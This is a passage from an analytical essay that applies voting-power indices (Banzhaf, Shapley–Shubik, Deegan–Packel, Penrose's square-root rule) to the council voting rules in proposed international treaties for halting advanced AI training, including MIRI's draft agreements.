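A permanent member is decisive when the other four permanent members and at least four elected members vote yes. The ten elected members can vote in 1,024 ways, and fewer than four vote yes in 176 of these, which leaves 848. An elected member is decisive when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) calculates that there are 84 ways to choose those three. The 15 members' decisive cases add up to 5,080, so the Banzhaf index is 848/5,080, or 16.7%, for each permanent member and 84/5,080, or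 1.65%, for each elected member. Of the 32,768 possible coalitions, 848, or 2.6%, are winning.

The Shapley–Shubik index is 19.6% for each permanent member and 0.19% for each elected one. The two indices are similar for permanent members but differ by a factor of nearly nine for elected ones, because of how many members vote yes when each kind of member is decisive. The table breaks down a permanent member's power by the number of elected members voting yes, assuming the other four permanent members also vote yes.

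| Elected members voting yes | Cases | Contribution to Banzhaf measure | Contribution to Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 210 | 1.28% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 252 | 1.54% | 0.84% |
| 6 | 210 | 1.28% | 1.40% |
| 7 | 120 | 0.73% | 2.20% |
| 8 | 45 | 0.27% | 3.30% |
| 9 | 10 | 0.06% | 4.76% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01% | 6.67% |
| Total | 848 | 5.2% | 19.6% |

The last two rows, where at most one elected member opposes the proposal, contain 11 of the 848 cases in which a permanent member is decisive but account for 58% of its Shapley–Shubik index. An elected member is decisive in 84 cases, all with exactly eight of the other 14 members voting yes, and the index gives little weight to such nearly even splits.

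For a vote on lifting a halt, the Shapley–Shubik figures for the elected members seem more accurate, since new evidence about safety would probably move most members the same way. The five permanent members would rarely all agree while the elected members split four to six.

Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, adds a third index, Deegan–Packel, which counts only winning coalitions that would lose if any member left and divides the credit for each equally among its members. In the Security Council, each of these coalitions contains all five permanent members and four of the ten elected members. An elected member therefore belongs to 40% of them, and a permanent member has only 2.5 times as much power, compared with about 10 times on the Banzhaf index and 100 times on the Shapley–Shubik index. Abe worries that critics of a rule will quote whichever index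 makes power look most concentrated, and that supporters will quote whichever makes it look least concentrated.

Abe's remedy is to measure concentration by summing the squares of the members' Deegan–Packel values. The Security Council scores 0.081, against 0.067 for 15 equal members. The score seems a poor summary of a council in which any of five governments can stop any proposal. Abe acknowledges the related limit that a council of nine scores the same under unanimity as under simple majority.

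The two indices can even move in opposite directions after the same change. Until the council was enlarged in 1965, it had 11 members and needed seven votes. *Designing Stable Elections* concludes from the Banzhaf index that the enlargement gave elected members more power, and each one's index rose slightly, from 1.59% to 1.65%. But on the Shapley–Shubik index, each elected member's power fell from 0.22% to 0.19%. Their combined share still rose, because the number of elected members grew from six to ten.

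*Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) considers an elected member that refuses to vote the same way as one of the five permanent members. Every winning coalition contains all five, so the elected member can never belong to one and its power falls to zero. A small state elected to resist one great power's wish to resume training would be in this position. The great power could still fail to find nine votes, but the small state's vote would make no difference.

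### What happens when a permanent member abstains

The calculations so far leave out abstention. In the council's practice, a permanent member that abstains does not block a resolution, though its abstention doesn't count towards the nine votes needed to pass it. The weighted version of the rule, with its quota of 39, gives the wrong result in this case, because the other members cannot reach 39 without the abstaining member's seven votes.

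If one permanent member abstains and the other 14 members vote yes or no, the resolution needs yes votes from the other four permanent members and at least five elected ones. This happens in 638 of the 16,384 ways those 14 can vote. The resolution would pass in 848 cases if the permanent member voted yes, and in none if it voted no. About three quarters of the member's influence comes from withholding its veto, and a quarter from adding its vote. Elected members gain influence from the abstention because each is now decisive when exactly four of the other nine vote yes, which can happen in 126 ways, compared with 84 when the permanent member votes yes.

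If the permanent members only ever voted yes or abstained, the council would decide by a simple vote with a quota of nine out of 15. All members would have equal power, and the power to act would be 30.4% instead of 2.6%. The real council falls between these figures, depending on how often permanent members abstain on resolutions they dislike instead of vetoing them. Game theorists have extended the indices to votes with a third option, and *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index* (2016) cites several such works. But any single figure would still depend on how likely abstention is, which the voting rule doesn't determine.

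Abstention would let a government allow training to resume without endorsing it. But negotiators who copied only part of the rule could misjudge its effect. Abstaining would block a proposal if the treaty required yes votes from all five, but if the treaty required only that none of the five vote no, a government that abstained because it was unsure about safety would help lift the halt.

### A fifteen-seat council with equal votes

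*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. According to the annotations, the draft is illustrative, and its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Gaps are to be expected, but the voting rules are specific enough to analyse.

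The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and create an International Superintelligence Agency. Article III gives the agency a 15-member Executive Council, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected seats. The parties fill the elected seats for two-year terms, with attention to geographic balance. Each council member has one vote. The seats are divided as they are on the Security Council, but no member has a veto. Appointing or recalling the Director-General, who heads the agency, takes a two-thirds majority, and other council decisions generally take a simple majority.

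With all 15 members voting, the quota is eight. Each member is decisive when exactly seven of the other 14 vote yes, which happens in 3,432 of 16,384 cases, or 20.9%. Each member has a Banzhaf index and a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/15. Eight of the ten elected members could end a halt that all five permanent members wanted to keep.

Low attendance can further reduce the number of votes needed. The council can meet with two thirds of its members, which is ten, and a change to the training limit needs a majority of members "present and voting". If ten attend, six votes are enough. The ten could all be elected members, so the limit could change with no permanent member present. If "voting" excludes abstainers, as it does in the UN General Assembly, three votes would carry the change when ten members attend and five abstain.

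Members can also block a decision by staying away. When all 15 attend, it takes eight no votes to defeat a proposal, but if six boycott, the remaining nine are too few for the council to act. The five permanent members could therefore block a vote by leaving with one ally. If they left without one, they would only help their opponents.

### A council of two

In November 2025 MIRI published a different draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has the same training limit, but its Executive Council initially consists only of the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and each member can also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement. The council may invite other parties to its discussions, but they have no vote.

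This voting rule is [2; 1, 1], with every other party a null player. The two governments each have a Banzhaf index of 50%, the same as when votes are weighted by computing power and the quota is one at which only the two large states matter. Weighting by computing power still gives the small states votes, which could become decisive under a different quota, while this rule excludes those states by design.

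The United States and China also have influence over training within the limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility, so an Indian or French developer would need two foreign governments to agree. Under *Article IV* of the fifteen-seat draft, an international agency reviews these runs instead, and a run is approved by default if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless it extends the deadline.

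The council of two can admit more members if both founders agree. If the larger council also decided by consensus, each new member would have a veto, making it harder for either founder to end the halt. With five members, only one of the 32 possible combinations of votes would lift the halt, compared with one of four with two members. MIRI says it keeps the number of deciding states small for flexibility, but it expects that other states with significant power or leverage over AI development may join.

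The main text of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as published in July in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on AI safety and ethics, describes the same US–China council and gives the same reasons for it. The proceedings refer readers to the appendices of the full paper for the treaty articles instead of reprinting them, so the articles of November 2025 still apply.

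### Amending the treaty and raising the limit

The two drafts differ most in how a halt could end. In the fifteen-seat draft, the formal rule is unanimity. Article XIV allows any party to propose an amendment, but at least a third of the parties must support considering it, and all of them must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so every party still has a veto.

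However, training could resume without an amendment. The same article allows the agency's secretariat, with a majority of the council, to change "specific definitions and implementation methods", and *Article IV* explicitly lets the secretariat modify the training limit. In a treaty with 190 parties, one party could block repeal of the ban, but eight council members, or six at a thinly attended meeting, could raise the limit so high that the ban no longer stopped anyone.

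A party could object that such an increase defeats the treaty's purpose, since a fundamental revision of an article's purpose does require an amendment. But the draft has no court, and disputes about implementation go to the Executive Council, so the majority that raised the limit would also judge whether it had the right to. Every party votes in the yearly Conference of the Parties, which sets overall policy and elects the ten non-permanent members, but the draft gives the Conference no role in changing the limit. Voting members out would take time because only half of the elected seats come up each year, and a training run could finish before then.

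A council majority can therefore end the halt by acting on a proposal from the secretariat. A government deciding whether to sign might overestimate its veto over amendments, which would give it very little protection against an early end to the halt. The veto would be more effective at blocking improvements to the rules. Changing the voting procedure requires an amendment, so even after the council had raised the limit by majority, any one party could block a move to require a larger majority in future.

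The draft also makes it harder to exempt one kind of training from the limit than to raise the limit for everybody, which is odd because the usual worry is that exemptions are the easy way out of a halt. Under *Article IV*, permission for a particular kind of training above the limit, such as medical AI, needs two thirds of the council. If all 15 members vote and nine favour an exemption, they are one short of the ten they need, but they have more than enough votes to raise the limit for everybody.

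The draft uses the same easy procedure to raise the limit as to lower it, but the drafters' reason for that procedure justifies it only for reductions. A treaty that needed 190 ratifications for each reduction could not keep up with better algorithms.

The US–China draft largely closes the gap. Both governments must agree to any amendment, which needs the council's consensus, and to any lasting change to the limit, which needs the council's approval and which either member can veto. Exemptions are somewhat easier, because the technical body can grant them unless one of the two governments objects. MIRI presents the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. That is plausible when the pressure falls on one government, but commercial pressure could easily affect both at once. If each government is equally likely to vote for or against lifting the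 halt, both vote to lift it a quarter of the time when their votes are independent and half the time when they always vote the same way.

### The power to propose

In the fifteen-seat draft, the secretariat proposes changes to the limit through the Director-General, and the council accepts or rejects them. Neither the council's majority nor any party can start the procedure for raising the limit, so the Director-General in effect has a veto without sitting on the council.

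One can model the Director-General's power to make proposals by adding the Director-General as a sixteenth member whose yes vote is always required. The Director-General is then decisive whenever a majority of the council votes yes, which is half the time. A council member is decisive only if the Director-General makes a proposal and exactly seven of the other 14 members support it, so its Banzhaf measure falls from 20.9% to 10.5%. The Director-General, whom no draft article describes as a voter, has a Banzhaf index of 24% and a Shapley–Shubik index of 50%, compared with 5% and 3.3% for each government on the council.

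These figures also leave out the proposer's power to choose what is put to the vote. Suppose that the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the median council member prefers 10^25, and all members judge limits by how many factors of ten they are from their favourite. The median member will accept any limit between 10^24 and 10^26, because any such limit is closer to 10^25 than the current one is. A Director-General who favours more training can therefore get almost 10^26 through the council, while one who favours caution can propose nothing and keep the limit at 10^24. With the same council and voting rule, the limit can differ by a factor of nearly 100 depending on who is Director-General.

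The Director-General also has better access to information than Council members do. Under *Article XIII*, the agency tests AI models, and the results help determine whether the limits need to change. The agency may give the parties a summary of the results, but it doesn't have to. Council members could therefore vote on a proposal when only the Director-General has seen all the evidence for it.

In urgent cases where inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the training limit for up to 30 days without waiting for the council. This condition suggests emergency reductions, but the text also permits increases, and their effects could outlast the 30 days. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips could perform about 10^25 operations in that time, ten times the limit, and the resulting model would still exist even if the council then restored the old limit.

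The main check on the Director-General is recall, which requires ten votes if all 15 members take part. A Director-General with six supporters on the council is therefore safe from recall for the rest of a four-year term, even if the other nine members want a different policy. In the US–China draft, proposals matter less because the council sets policy and can revise the agreement on its own initiative. Each government can also veto the Director-General's actions, although removing the Director-General would presumably require both governments to agree.

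### Participation, enforcement and the states left out

One argument for giving great powers a privileged position is that a halt needs their participation. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the halt might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Neither country is likely to join a body that can outvote it, such as the fifteen-seat council. MIRI expects nearly every other state to join a coalition led by the two.

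Great powers would also do much of the enforcing. No agency could compel the United States or China to comply. Both have the intelligence services to look for hidden chips and the economic power to punish states that stay outside the agreement. A decision to keep the halt would have little effect if neither government was willing to enforce it. In the US–China draft, each government runs its own verification effort and receives everything the technical body learns.

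These arguments support a privilege for the United States and China more than for the Security Council's five permanent members. Britain, France and Russia have little of the world's computing power, and their permanent seats reflect the outcome of World War II. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so its cooperation would be essential, but it is not a UN member. MIRI suggests that Taiwan do what it has done with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and declare itself bound by the agreement without signing, which would give it obligations but no vote.

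Great-power status is also hard to take away once granted. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed enlarging the Security Council to 11 permanent and 14 elected members, but the attempt failed. According to Abe, two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent council members, must ratify a change to the council's rules, so each of the five can block any loss of its own privilege. Under MIRI's draft, both members of the two-member council would have to consent to any change to it. The balance of AI power may shift long before either government is willing to give up its position.

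The most serious objection is that the US–China draft lets two parties decide when the danger has passed, even though it declares that superintelligence "anywhere on earth, would be a threat to all Parties". Those two also have the most to gain from resuming. If both decided to train again, perhaps because each feared that the other was about to withdraw, the remaining parties would have no vote with which to stop them. MIRI discusses conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems (problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but the articles do not bind the council to them.

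The excluded states would also find it hard to leave. Both drafts allow withdrawal on 12 months' notice (*Article XV* in the fifteen-seat draft). In MIRI's version, a departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment for making more. If it then works towards superintelligence, it could still face sanctions and, as a last resort, military action. These terms are understandable in a treaty meant to prevent extinction, but they weaken the usual reply that a state unhappy with its lack of votes need not take part.

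Participation and enforcement seem to justify a veto for the United States and China over raising the limit, but they don't justify denying every other country a vote. A treaty could keep the 15-member council and require eight votes, including those of the United States and China. The next table compares this rule with the others, using Coleman's measures for a halt that stands until a vote lifts it.

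| Rule for lifting the halt | Power to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Power to prevent of an elected member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council rule, without abstention | 2.6% | 100% | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| Eight of 15 equal votes | 50% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| Eight of 15, on the Director-General's proposal | 25% | 20.9% | 7.0% | 20.9% |
| US–China consensus | 25% | 100% | 33.3% | no elected members |
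| Eight of 15, including the US and China | 17.7% | 100% | 21.6% | 13.6% |

Under the last rule, each great power could stop the other from resuming, and the two together would still need the votes of six of the other 13 members. Washington and Beijing might resent losing some of their ability to end the halt, but others could not end it against their will. The rule would protect the other parties only if it covered exemptions and emergency increases as well as the limit itself, and if it required eight votes even when some members were absent.

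## The Penrose square-root rule

Weighting votes by computing power or great-power status ignores how many people each government represents. The obvious democratic alternative is to make votes proportional to population. In 1946, while the voting rules of the new United Nations were still under debate, Lionel Penrose argued that proportional votes would give the citizens of large states too much influence.

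Penrose's problem involves two stages of voting. In each state, the citizens choose their government's position by majority. The governments then vote in a council, where each must cast all its votes the same way. A citizen's vote changes the council's decision only if it is decisive at home and the home government's votes are decisive in the council. If these two events are independent, the citizen's influence is the product of their probabilities. Penrose wanted this product to be the same for every citizen in every state.

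### How often one citizen is decisive

Suppose a state has N citizens, where N is odd, and each independently votes yes or no with equal probability. A citizen is decisive only if the others split evenly. If there are 2j others, they can split into j yes votes and j no votes in (2j)!/(j! × j!) of the 2^(2j) possible ways. A citizen's probability of being decisive is therefore 2/4, or 50%, with three citizens, 6/16, or 37.5%, with five, and about 8% with 101.

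The factorials become unmanageable for a whole country, so Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, replace them with Stirling's approximation, n! ≈ √(2πn) × (n/e)^n. The number of even splits is then

√(4πj) × (2j/e)^(2j) / [2πj × (j/e)^(2j)] = 2^(2j) / √(πj)

Dividing by the 2^(2j) possible ways leaves 1/√(πj). Since j is about N/2,

Probability that one citizen is decisive ≈ √(2/(πN))

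For 101 citizens, the approximation puts a citizen's chance of being decisive at 7.94%, against an exact value of 7.96%. Quadrupling the population only halves that chance.

In 2003, Germany had 82.54 million people and Luxembourg had 0.45 million, a ratio of 183 to 1. If we count everyone as a voter, a German is decisive at home about once in 11,400 votes and a Luxembourger about once in 840, or 13.5 times as often. For a German and a Luxembourger to have equal total influence, Germany must be decisive in the council 13.5 times as often as Luxembourg. If Germany were decisive 183 times as often, in proportion to population, each German would have 13.5 times the influence of a Luxembourger, and if the two states were decisive equally often, that advantage would be reversed.

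This is Penrose's square-root law: citizens have equal influence when each state's voting power is proportional to the square root of its population.

### From voting power to weights

The law calls for voting power proportional to the square root of population, but weights set in that proportion do not always produce it. Suppose three states have populations of 9 million, 4 million and 1 million. Their square-root weights are 3, 2 and 1, and a simple majority takes 4 votes. The largest state is decisive in three of the four ways the other two can vote, and each of the smaller states is decisive in one. The middle state has no more power than the smallest, and each of its citizens has half as much influence as a citizen of the smallest. A quota of 5 makes the smallest state a null player, which is never decisive, and a quota of 6 gives all three states equal power, so no quota gives the desired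 ratio of 3 to 2 to 1.

Small councils often have this problem because they allow so few different distributions of power. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, note that five members can have only 117 structurally different weighted voting rules, whatever their weights and quota. In a larger council, power can come very close to weight at the right quota:

Quota = ½ × [1 + √(w₁² + w₂² + … )]

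Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the members' shares of the votes. This general formula gave a quota of 61% for the IMF.

The formula works because of the shape of the bell curve. If each state is equally likely to vote yes or no, the yes side gets half the votes on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total usually is from that average, is half the square root in the formula, so the quota is one standard deviation above the average.

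A state is decisive when the other states' yes votes fall within a range just below the quota, and this range is as wide as the state's own weight. For every state, the middle of this range is the same distance above the average of the others' yes votes. If the bell curve were a straight line across the range, power would be almost exactly proportional to weight. The curve is closest to straight one standard deviation from its centre, where it switches from bending downwards to bending upwards.

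A total at least one standard deviation above average occurs about 16% of the time. The power to act at this quota is therefore about 16%, whatever the weights, provided no state is too large for the bell curve to be a good approximation. If a halt stands until lifted, this quota would make it considerably harder to end than a simple majority would.

Square-root weights also have a justification that doesn't depend on the power index. In *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers*, Felsenthal and Machover distinguish the aim of giving citizens equal influence from that of bringing the council as close as possible to the wishes of the majority of all citizens. The second aim also supports square-root weights. If opinions are independent, the average gap between yes and no votes within a state grows with the square root of its population, and this gap is the net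 support that its government brings to the council. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) states that, with independent voters, square-root weights minimize the expected difference between the council's margin and the popular margin.

### The Jagiellonian compromise

In 2004 Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, proposed square-root weights for the Council of the European Union, with a single quota to replace the several conditions in the existing rules. The media called the plan the Jagiellonian Compromise. Their paper *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* calculates each state's Banzhaf index at a range of quotas. With 25 member states, every state's power was very close to its weight at a quota of 62%. With 27, the best quota was 61.4%, compared with 61.6% from the formula.

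The main alternative was the double majority of states and population that the Council now uses. The next table compares the two. The last column shows each state's index under the double majority divided by its square-root weight. A value of 1 means that the state's citizens have exactly an equal share of influence.

| State | Population, millions | Index, double majority | Square-root weight | Index, compromise | Citizen's influence, double majority |
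|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 82.54 | 11.87% | 9.55% | 9.54% | 1.24 |
| France | 59.64 | 8.74% | 8.11% | 8.12% | 1.08 |
| Poland | 38.22 | 5.89% | 6.49% | 6.50% | 0.91 |
| Greece | 11.01 | 2.88% | 3.49% | 3.49% | 0.83 |
| Ireland | 3.96 | 2.02% | 2.09% | 2.09% | 0.97 |
| Malta | 0.40 | 1.58% | 0.66% | 0.66% | 2.4 |

Medium-sized states lose under the double majority because the population requirement favours the four largest states and the requirement for a majority of states favours the smallest. Penrose warned in 1952 that a double vote of this kind would favour large countries.

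Several governments supported square-root weights. *Welfarism and the assessment of social decision rules* (Beisbart and Hartmann, 2006) reports that Sweden proposed them in an earlier round of negotiations, and that Jacques Chirac, then president of France, asked what the political significance of the square root was. *Invariably suboptimal* (Kirsch and Langner, 2010) reports that the Polish government proposed the Jagiellonian Compromise at the EU's Brussels summit in 2007, but the other leaders chose the double majority instead. An earlier version of the paper (2008) mentions an open letter from about 50 scientists who supported the plan.

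Kirsch and Langner suppose that the leaders did not want to overhaul the voting rules at such a late stage. Another reason may be that, as the table shows, Germany would have lost a fifth of its index under the compromise, while Poland would have gained a tenth. Kurz and colleagues remark that politicians invoked Penrose when it suited their interests, and people negotiating a halt would probably do the same.

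Kirsch and Langner also found that changing only the quotas in the EU's treaties could not bring the distribution of voting power substantially closer to the square-root rule. Square-root voting has had more success in less contentious bodies. Słomczyński and Życzkowski list the International Mycological Association, the International Genetics Federation and the World Federalist Movement among its users.

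### Undivided votes and faithful governments

The square-root law depends on each government casting all its votes the same way. If governments could split their votes in the same proportions as their citizens' opinions, votes proportional to population would reproduce the result of a referendum, apart from rounding.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński use Italy, Spain and Malta to illustrate the problem. In their example, Italians favour a proposal by 30 million to 29 million, a majority of Malta's 0.4 million people agree, and all 43 million Spaniards are against. With votes proportional to population, Italy and Malta outvote Spain, although opponents outnumber supporters by more than two to one. Square-root weights would not change this result, because Italy and Malta would still have 56% of the votes, enough for a simple majority. The rule can reduce such mismatches only on average.

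The law also assumes that governments follow majority opinion at home. Felsenthal and Machover call this a "democratic idealization", and argue that citizens must deal with a government that often defies them, because the council's voting rule cannot. That answer is fair for the EU, but less so for an AI halt. China does not hold competitive national elections, so a Chinese citizen's chance of deciding the government's position is far below √(2/(πN)), and giving the government more votes would not give that citizen more influence.

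### Independent and evenly divided citizens

The assumption about citizens' opinions is much harder to defend. If 82.54 million people each voted by tossing a coin, the gap between yes and no would average about 7,200 votes, less than 0.01% of the population. No opinion poll could detect such a gap, and few real questions divide a country so evenly.

The square-root formula fails if voters lean even slightly toward one side. In a state of one million citizens who vote independently, each with a 50% chance of voting yes, a given citizen is decisive about once in 1,250 votes. Raising that chance to 51% reduces the probability of being decisive by a factor of nearly 10^87.

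Supporters of the law reply that it is not meant to predict votes. A constitution must last for decades and cover proposals nobody has thought of, so its designers should ignore what they know about current opinion. Felsenthal and Machover borrow the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance" for this stance, and regard random voting as the most neutral assumption. Życzkowski and Słomczyński add that it is hard to design a rival rule around correlations that vary from issue to issue and change over time.

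Designers who know nothing about future proposals also don't know whether opinion will be evenly divided. Suppose they treat every probability of a yes vote from 0 to 1 as equally likely, separately for each state. Every number of yes votes among the other 2j citizens, from 0 to 2j, is then equally likely, so the probability of an even split is 1/(2j+1), or 1/N. Under this assumption, a Luxembourger is 183 times as likely to be decisive at home as a German, and equal influence requires voting power proportional to population.

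This is the assumption behind the Shapley–Shubik index, applied to the citizens of each state. It seems at least as neutral as a coin toss. Since these two reasonable ways to express ignorance lead to different rules, ignorance alone cannot justify the square-root rule.

### When proportional power becomes fair

Voters' opinions are never perfectly independent, so whether the square-root rule applies depends on how much correlation it can tolerate. Kirsch and Langner say that the rule still holds if the correlation is not too strong. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2017), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, found that the rule is "fragile" and that differences of opinion between states quickly make proportionality the fair rule.

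The model concerns choices on a scale, such as the level of a subsidy. For a halt, the choice could be how high to set a limit on training. Each government takes the position of its median citizen, the one in the middle when citizens are ordered by preference. The council then adopts the weighted median of the governments' positions, where neither the governments that want a higher level nor those that want a lower one have a majority of the votes.

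If citizens' preferences are independent, the median preference varies less by chance in a large state than in a small one. The position of a state four times as large is therefore twice as likely to fall in the middle of the council, regardless of how many votes the state has. Giving that state twice the votes then makes it four times as likely to determine the result, which is proportional to its population. In this model, the square-root result holds only for a simple majority.

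Now suppose that each state also has a national tendency, which moves all its citizens' preferences in the same direction by the same random amount. In the version of the model with normal distributions, the variance of a state's position is

πσ² / (2N) + τ²

where σ is the standard deviation of individual preferences within a state and τ that of the national tendency. The first term shrinks as the population grows, and the second does not. Suppose τ is only 1% of σ. The correlation between two citizens of the same state is then just 0.0001, yet the second term is already 25 times the first for a state as small as Malta. Germany is about 2% more likely than Malta to have a position at the centre of the scale, instead of 14 times as likely.

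With that advantage almost gone, Germany's votes have to reflect its larger population, so the fair weights are close to proportional to population. More precisely, the members' Shapley–Shubik indices should be proportional to population. Kurz and colleagues show that this version of the rule also works for quotas above one half, as long as the national tendencies are strong enough.

The result also holds when the council votes yes or no instead of choosing from a scale. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* considers such votes when a common bias affects everyone in a country, and also arrives at weights proportional to population. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) concludes from a review of the literature that Penrose's rule "lacks robustness". Kurz and colleagues stop short of recommending proportional power for the EU, because there may be moral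 reasons to design a constitution as if national differences did not exist. But they think assuming independence requires a special justification, which seems right, since slight correlation is enough to overturn the rule.

### Equal influence or equal benefit

Fairness could also depend on what citizens gain from the council's decisions. *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives* (Beisbart and Bovens, 2007) compares voting rules by the average benefit to citizens and by how equally the benefits are distributed.

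| Interests of people in the same state | Best weights for average benefit | Best weights for equal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | Square root of population | Square root of population |
| Perfectly correlated | Proportional to population | Equal for every state |

If interests within a state are uncorrelated, most individual gains and losses cancel out. The state's total stake then grows only with the square root of its population, so square-root weights favor a high average benefit across citizens. Citizens of a larger state also benefit less when their government gets the outcome it voted for, because the government more often acts against their individual interests. The larger state's extra votes compensate for this.

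If everyone in a state has the same interests, a state with ten times as many people has ten times as much at stake, so weights proportional to population give the highest average benefit. But each citizen gains fully whenever their government gets its way, so citizens of different states benefit equally only if their governments get their way equally often, which requires giving each state one vote.

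These results assume that states' interests are independent of each other, but Beisbart and Hartmann (2010), in *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules under interstate utility dependencies*, found the results fairly stable without that assumption. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, found that the rule with the highest total expected benefit gives each state a weight and keeps the status quo unless the weighted votes for change reach a quota.

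In a vote on lifting a halt, people in the same state would probably share some interests and disagree on others. A country with a large AI industry could gain tax revenue and military strength from resuming, but some of its workers might lose their jobs. People in a state are therefore likely to lean at least slightly the same way, which is enough to undermine Penrose's argument for square roots. Giving people equal influence then favours weights closer to proportional to population, while giving them equal benefit favours weights closer to equal across states. Square-root weights lie between the two, so they may be a sensible compromise, but negotiators shouldn't claim that mathematics has shown them to be fair.

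### Square roots of population in a halt vote

If every country joined a halt, votes proportional to population would put China and India far ahead of the rest. On 2005 populations, China would have 20.3%, India 16.8% and the United States 4.6%. Square-root weights would reduce these shares to 5.0%, 4.6% and 2.4%. India has since overtaken China, but newer populations would change the square-root shares by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The quota formula gives 55.6%, lower than for the EU because there are many more members and none has a large share.

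Under this rule, no state is close to having a veto. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but it could block a proposal alone only if the quota were above 97.6%, so it would have strong reason to stay out. Square roots of population therefore can't be the only basis for votes on a halt if American participation is essential.

The treaty could still use square-root weights in a double majority. It would weight one vote by computing power and the other by the square root of population, and require both to pass. Unlike a requirement for a majority of states, the population vote would prevent a large number of very small states from blocking a proposal that governments representing most of the world's people supported.

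### Square roots of computing power

Taking square roots of compute shares instead of populations is a different proposal, which Penrose's argument doesn't support. The square root in his law comes from the chance of an even split among citizens. Chips don't vote on their government's position, so there is no individual influence to equalize. The square root would only shrink large differences between shares, as a cube root would.

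In the council of seven states, the United States has 75% of the computing power, China has 15% and five other states have 2% each. The square roots of these percentages are about 8.66, 3.87 and 1.41, which give the United States 44.2% of the votes, China 19.8% and each small state 7.2%. The United States is no longer a dictator under a simple majority, which it was when votes were proportional to compute.

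But the United States' power hardly falls. Like Europe in the ITER example, it can now pass a proposal with any one partner, while the other six members must all agree to pass one without it. It is therefore decisive in 62 of 64 cases, and every other member is decisive in 2. China has no more power than a small state, even though it has nearly three times as many votes.

The next table shows how much depends on the quota.

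| Quota with square-root weights | US decisive | China decisive | Each small state decisive | Banzhaf index: US, China, each small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 62 | 2 | 2 | 83.8%, 2.7%, 2.7% |
| 52% | 57 | 7 | 5 | 64.0%, 7.9%, 5.6% |
| Two thirds | 37 | 25 | 5 | 42.5%, 28.7%, 5.7% |
| 75.5% | 27 | 25 | 5 | 35.1%, 32.5%, 6.5% |

The last row uses the quota formula, which fails here because it assumes that vote totals roughly follow a bell curve. In a council of seven with one very large member, they don't, and China ends up with nearly as much power as the United States despite having less than half as many votes. A two-thirds quota brings the US index close to its share of the votes, but it also gives the United States a veto.

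Cube roots reduce the US share to 32.5%. Under a simple majority, the United States is then decisive in 52 of 64 cases, China in 12 and each small state in 8. Penrose's work gives no reason to prefer one root over the other, so negotiators would have to choose based on their effects on power.

The square-root rule works better with the newer compute shares, because more states split the compute outside the United States. If the United States has 72%, China 10% and nine small states 2% each, the US share of the votes falls to 34.8%. Under a simple majority, the United States is still decisive in 930 of the 1,024 ways the other ten states can vote, and its Banzhaf index is 60%.

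The square-root rule also rewards states for spreading chips across borders, since a state's first chips add far more to its votes than later ones. Suppose votes depend on where chips are located, and the United States moves 10 of its 75 percentage points to ten allies that had none, and they join the council. The square root of the United States' share falls only from 8.66 to 8.06, while each ally's rises from 0 to 1. Together they would have 62% of the votes, up from 44% for the United States alone, and inspectors would have ten more countries to watch.

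## How power shifts when weights, members or alliances change

A state can change the weights deliberately by spreading its chips among allies, but compute shares also shift for reasons unrelated to voting. They change much faster than permanent seats or population shares. If world capacity kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, as Epoch AI estimates, with 78% of new chips going to the United States and no old chips being retired, the US share would rise from 72% to about 76% in a year. With a quota of 75%, the United States would need a partner to win a vote at the start of that year, but by the end it would be a dictator, meaning it could win alone.

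### Jumps in power

Weights affect a power index only by determining which coalitions win. A member's weight can change without affecting anyone's power until some coalition reaches the quota or falls below it, at which point several members' power changes at once.

The council of seven has a quota of 80, and the United States has 75 votes, China 15 and five small states 2 each. The table shows in how many of 64 cases each member is decisive as the United States gradually rises to 80 votes, each small state falls to 1 and China stays at 15.

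| US share | Small states that can replace China as the US partner | US decisive | China decisive | Each small state decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to just under 76.7% | any three | 48 | 16 | 6 |
| 76.7% to just under 78.75% | any two | 58 | 6 | 4 |
| 78.75% to just under 80% | any one | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | no partner needed | 64 | 0 | 0 |

China's Banzhaf measure falls from 1/4 to zero even though its share of the votes stays the same. At each step the United States needs fewer votes from others, so the small states can more easily take China's place.

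A change in a member's rights may raise the measure only slightly. At a quota of 85, China gains a veto as soon as its share exceeds 15%, but its measure rises only from 31/64 to 32/64. Negotiators therefore need to check for vetoes separately.

### The paradox of new members

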